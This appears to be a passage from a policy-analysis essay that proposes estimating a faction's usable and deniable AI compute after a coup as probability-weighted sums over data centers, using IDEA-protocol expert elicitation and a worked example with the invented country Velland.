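A faction's ability to use a site's compute is better expressed as a probability than as a yes or no, because control over a site is a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) similarly describes a country's sovereignty over AI as a range, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers.

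The two totals are:

Expected usable capacity = sum over all sites of (capacity × p)

Expected deniable capacity = sum over all sites of (capacity × d)

"Run its own work" needs a threshold, just as coup datasets need one for success. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary". Marshall and Marshall require a month, so a coup whose leaders hold power for two weeks is a success only in the first dataset. A reasonable threshold for p is that the faction runs work of its choice on most of the site's chips for 24 hours. For d, it could be that the faction keeps everyone else's work off most of the chips for 24 hours. These thresholds are also arbitrary, but they ensure that all the experts answer the same question.

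By definition, the power to use a site includes the power to stop it, so d can never be lower than p for the same site and period. Coders can use this rule to check their values.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

Structured methods for collecting expert judgement give better estimates of p than a coder's guess. One of the easier methods to copy is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains it for conservation biologists, who often have to estimate things that nobody has measured.

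Each expert first answers alone. For a single event, they give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a number. The experts then see one another's answers under codenames and discuss them to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Each expert then answers again in private, and the coder averages these second answers.

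Hemming and colleagues advise phrasing questions as frequencies where possible. For a data center, the question might be, "Imagine 100 takeovers like this one. In how many would the faction be running its own work on most of this site's chips, for at least a day, within a week?" They suggest 10 to 20 participants and warn that age, publications and reputation are poor predictors of who will judge well. A useful panel would mix people who have run large clusters with specialists in the country and its army. The coder should withhold the national totals until after the first round, because people's estimates drift towards any number they have just read.

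Their example from the Great Barrier Reef shows how discussion can improve an estimate. A group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. One member's guess was so high that the first average was 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

No faction has seized a large AI cluster, so estimates of p cannot be checked against a known value. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones, but a panel's members can still share a mistaken view of how cloud companies behave under threat. Testing the experts on questions with known answers, such as how long past juntas took to get a telephone network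 working for them, partly addresses this.

The average can also hide disagreement. If half the panel answers 0.1 and half answers 0.9, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had answered 0.5. For this reason, Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing the individual answers next to the average.

### A worked example: Velland

The country of Velland and all the numbers about it are invented. The faction is a group of army officers and ministers who hold the capital's barracks and ministries on the first day. Capacities are in megawatts of IT power.

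| Site | MW | Chip owner's ultimate parent | Operator | Control plane | p, one week | p, one year | d, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | US company | The same company | United States | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 300 | Velland's state | US company that leases the site | United States | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 150 | Local company | The same company | Velland | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
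| D | 50 | Velland's government | The government | On site | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E (abroad) | 200 | Velland company | The same company | Velland | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Velland has 1,000 megawatts by location (A, B, C and D), 700 by ownership (B, C, D and E) and 400 by operational control (C, D and E). The faction's totals are:

- Usable within a week: 10 + 15 + 75 + 45 + 60 = 205 MW
- Usable within a year: 100 + 120 + 135 + 50 + 120 = 525 MW
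- Deniable within a week: 450 + 270 + 135 + 50 + 60 = 965 MW

At the ratio of chips to power used for Larkfield, 205 megawatts is about 254,000 H100-equivalents and 525 megawatts about 651,000.

In the first week, the government's site adds more to the usable total than the two American-run campuses, which together are sixteen times its size. After a year, those campuses supply 220 of the 525 usable megawatts. Site E adds to every total except the one by location, because the company that runs it has its executives and control plane in Velland.

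The deniable total covers one week only. Using the same d values for a year would break the rule that d can't be lower than p, because Site E has a one-year p of 0.6 and a d of 0.3. Raising that d to 0.6, the lowest value the rule allows, brings the one-year deniable total to 1,025 megawatts, which is more than Velland has on its own territory.

The three counts are special cases of the formula. Counting by operational control sets p to 1 for Sites C, D and E and to 0 for the other two. Counting by location sets it to 1 for everything in the country. The location count is within 35 megawatts of the one-week deniable total of 965 megawatts, but this is partly a coincidence, because 60 of those 965 megawatts are abroad. None of the three counts is close to 205 megawatts.

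### Which inputs move the result

Raising p by 0.1 adds 50 megawatts at Site A and only 5 at Site D, because A is ten times larger. But experts won't be equally unsure about every site. The "swing" is how much the total changes when p at one site goes from its lowest plausible value to its highest and p at the other sites stays the same. Suppose the panel's lowest and highest plausible values for p were as follows.

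| Site | p, one week | Swing (MW) | p, one year | Swing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–0.1 | 50 | 0.05–0.5 | 225 |
| B | 0–0.2 | 60 | 0.1–0.7 | 180 |
| C | 0.2–0.8 | 90 | 0.6–1.0 | 60 |
| D | 0.7–1.0 | 15 | 0.9–1.0 | 5 |
| E | 0.1–0.6 | 100 | 0.2–0.9 | 140 |

The panel should focus on the two sites that Velland's own companies run when estimating compute for the first week, and on the American-run campuses when estimating it for the year. The one-week total would be 85 megawatts if every site were at its lowest value and 400 megawatts if every site were at its highest.

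Getting an operator wrong can change the first-week total more than any of these swings. If a state company turned out to run Site B, and the panel gave it the same one-week p as Site C, the total would rise by 135 megawatts, to 340. The effect of missing a site also depends heavily on who runs it. A second government site of 50 megawatts would add 45 megawatts to the one-week total, while an overlooked American-run site of the same size would add 1.

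Capacity errors matter less. If the coder had mistaken facility power for IT power at every site, the correct figure would be 137 to 171 megawatts instead of 205, an error smaller than the panel's uncertainty. The choice of period matters most, since lengthening it from a week to a year adds 320 megawatts.

### The spread behind the sum

The expected value is an average over many possible takeovers, so the compute a faction gains in any one of them may differ from it. How much the outcomes vary depends on whether the faction tends to capture sites together.

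They probably do. If Washington told American companies to have nothing to do with the new rulers, Sites A and B would both become unusable. If it recognised them, both might cooperate. Suppose, as an extreme, that the sites always fall in order from easiest to hardest, so that a faction able to use a hard one can use all the easier ones as well. The one-week values of p then give these chances:

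| Sites the faction can use | Usable MW | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| D | 50 | 40% |
| D and C | 200 | 20% |
| D, C and E | 400 | 25% |
| D, C, E and B | 700 | 3% |
| All five | 1,200 | 2% |

The average is still 205 megawatts, but the faction has a 50% chance of getting 50 megawatts or none. It also has a 1 in 50 chance of getting everything, compared with about 1 in 7,400 if the five outcomes were independent. Over a year, still assuming the outcomes are linked, it has a 20% chance of getting all 1,200 megawatts and a 40% chance of getting 200 or less. Someone planning for the worst case would care much more about these probabilities than about the 525-megawatt figure.

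Reality lies between the two extremes. Epoch AI handles a related problem in its ownership data with Monte Carlo models, which draw the uncertain inputs at random many times and report the median along with the 5th and 95th percentiles. It warns that errors can be shared. For example, two companies' ranges may overlap only because both depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia chips. A model of a takeover could first draw the shared conditions, such as Washington's attitude, and then draw each site's outcome given those conditions. But the probabilities for the shared conditions would also be judgements.

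A faction may also have too few engineers to get every site working. With forty capable engineers, it might get Site B or Site C working, but not both. If the experts judge each site as though the faction gave it full attention, the sum of their estimates will be too high. The question should state that the faction is trying to use all the sites at once.

### Unknown operators and changed behaviour

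The example gives every site a known operator, but real data rarely do. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for more than half of their projects. When the operator is unknown, it is better to calculate the total twice, once as if the operator were domestic and once as if it were foreign, and report both. For Site B, the two totals would be 205 and 340. Using an average p instead would give a single total without showing that the operator is unknown.

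Governments and companies also have reasons to mislead whoever codes the data. Powell and Thyne leave coup plots out of their data partly because governments invent them to justify repression. A government that has spent heavily on "sovereign" data centers has a reason to describe a foreign-run site as its own, and an operator with nervous customers has a reason to understate how much its local staff can do.

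A harder problem is that the record describes a site under normal conditions, which a takeover would change. The American company at Site B might leave or keep serving the ministry, and the experts have to guess which, so p is partly a forecast of what a few executives would do in a crisis they have never faced. A company that learns its site has a high p may also move its administrators abroad, which would make the estimate wrong.

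The coup datasets are a poor model for deciding what to publish. Powell and Thyne could publish every row because their events were over. A published list of real data centers, ranked by how easily a named faction could take them over, might help the faction. For real countries, it would be safer to publish the method, the totals and the spread, and to show site-level values only to reviewers.

### When the three counts are enough

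Reporting 1,000, 700 and 400 megawatts side by side doesn't require convening a panel or imagining a coup. Two coders with the same sources should get nearly the same numbers. A reader who disagrees can point to the row that is wrong, whereas someone who disputes a probability of 0.3 can only offer another guess.

The counts are better for comparing many countries. Velland's five sites need 15 answers from each expert (two values of p and one of d per site), and Hemming and colleagues advise no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A country with 200 sites would need 600 answers from each expert. The coder could group similar sites and ask about each type, but the estimate would then start to resemble the count by operational control with a discount applied. The counts are also better when nobody has a particular faction in mind, or when the operators of most of the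 capacity are unknown, since the panel would then be judging the coder's guesses.

The estimate is worth making even for a single decision by one country. Suppose Velland's government is considering whether to end the American company's lease at Site B and have a state company run it. The location and ownership counts would not change. The operational control count would rise from 400 to 700 megawatts, which a minister could present as a gain in sovereignty. The one-week usable total would also rise, from 205 to 340 megawatts, because the faction would no longer need the cooperation of a company in another country.
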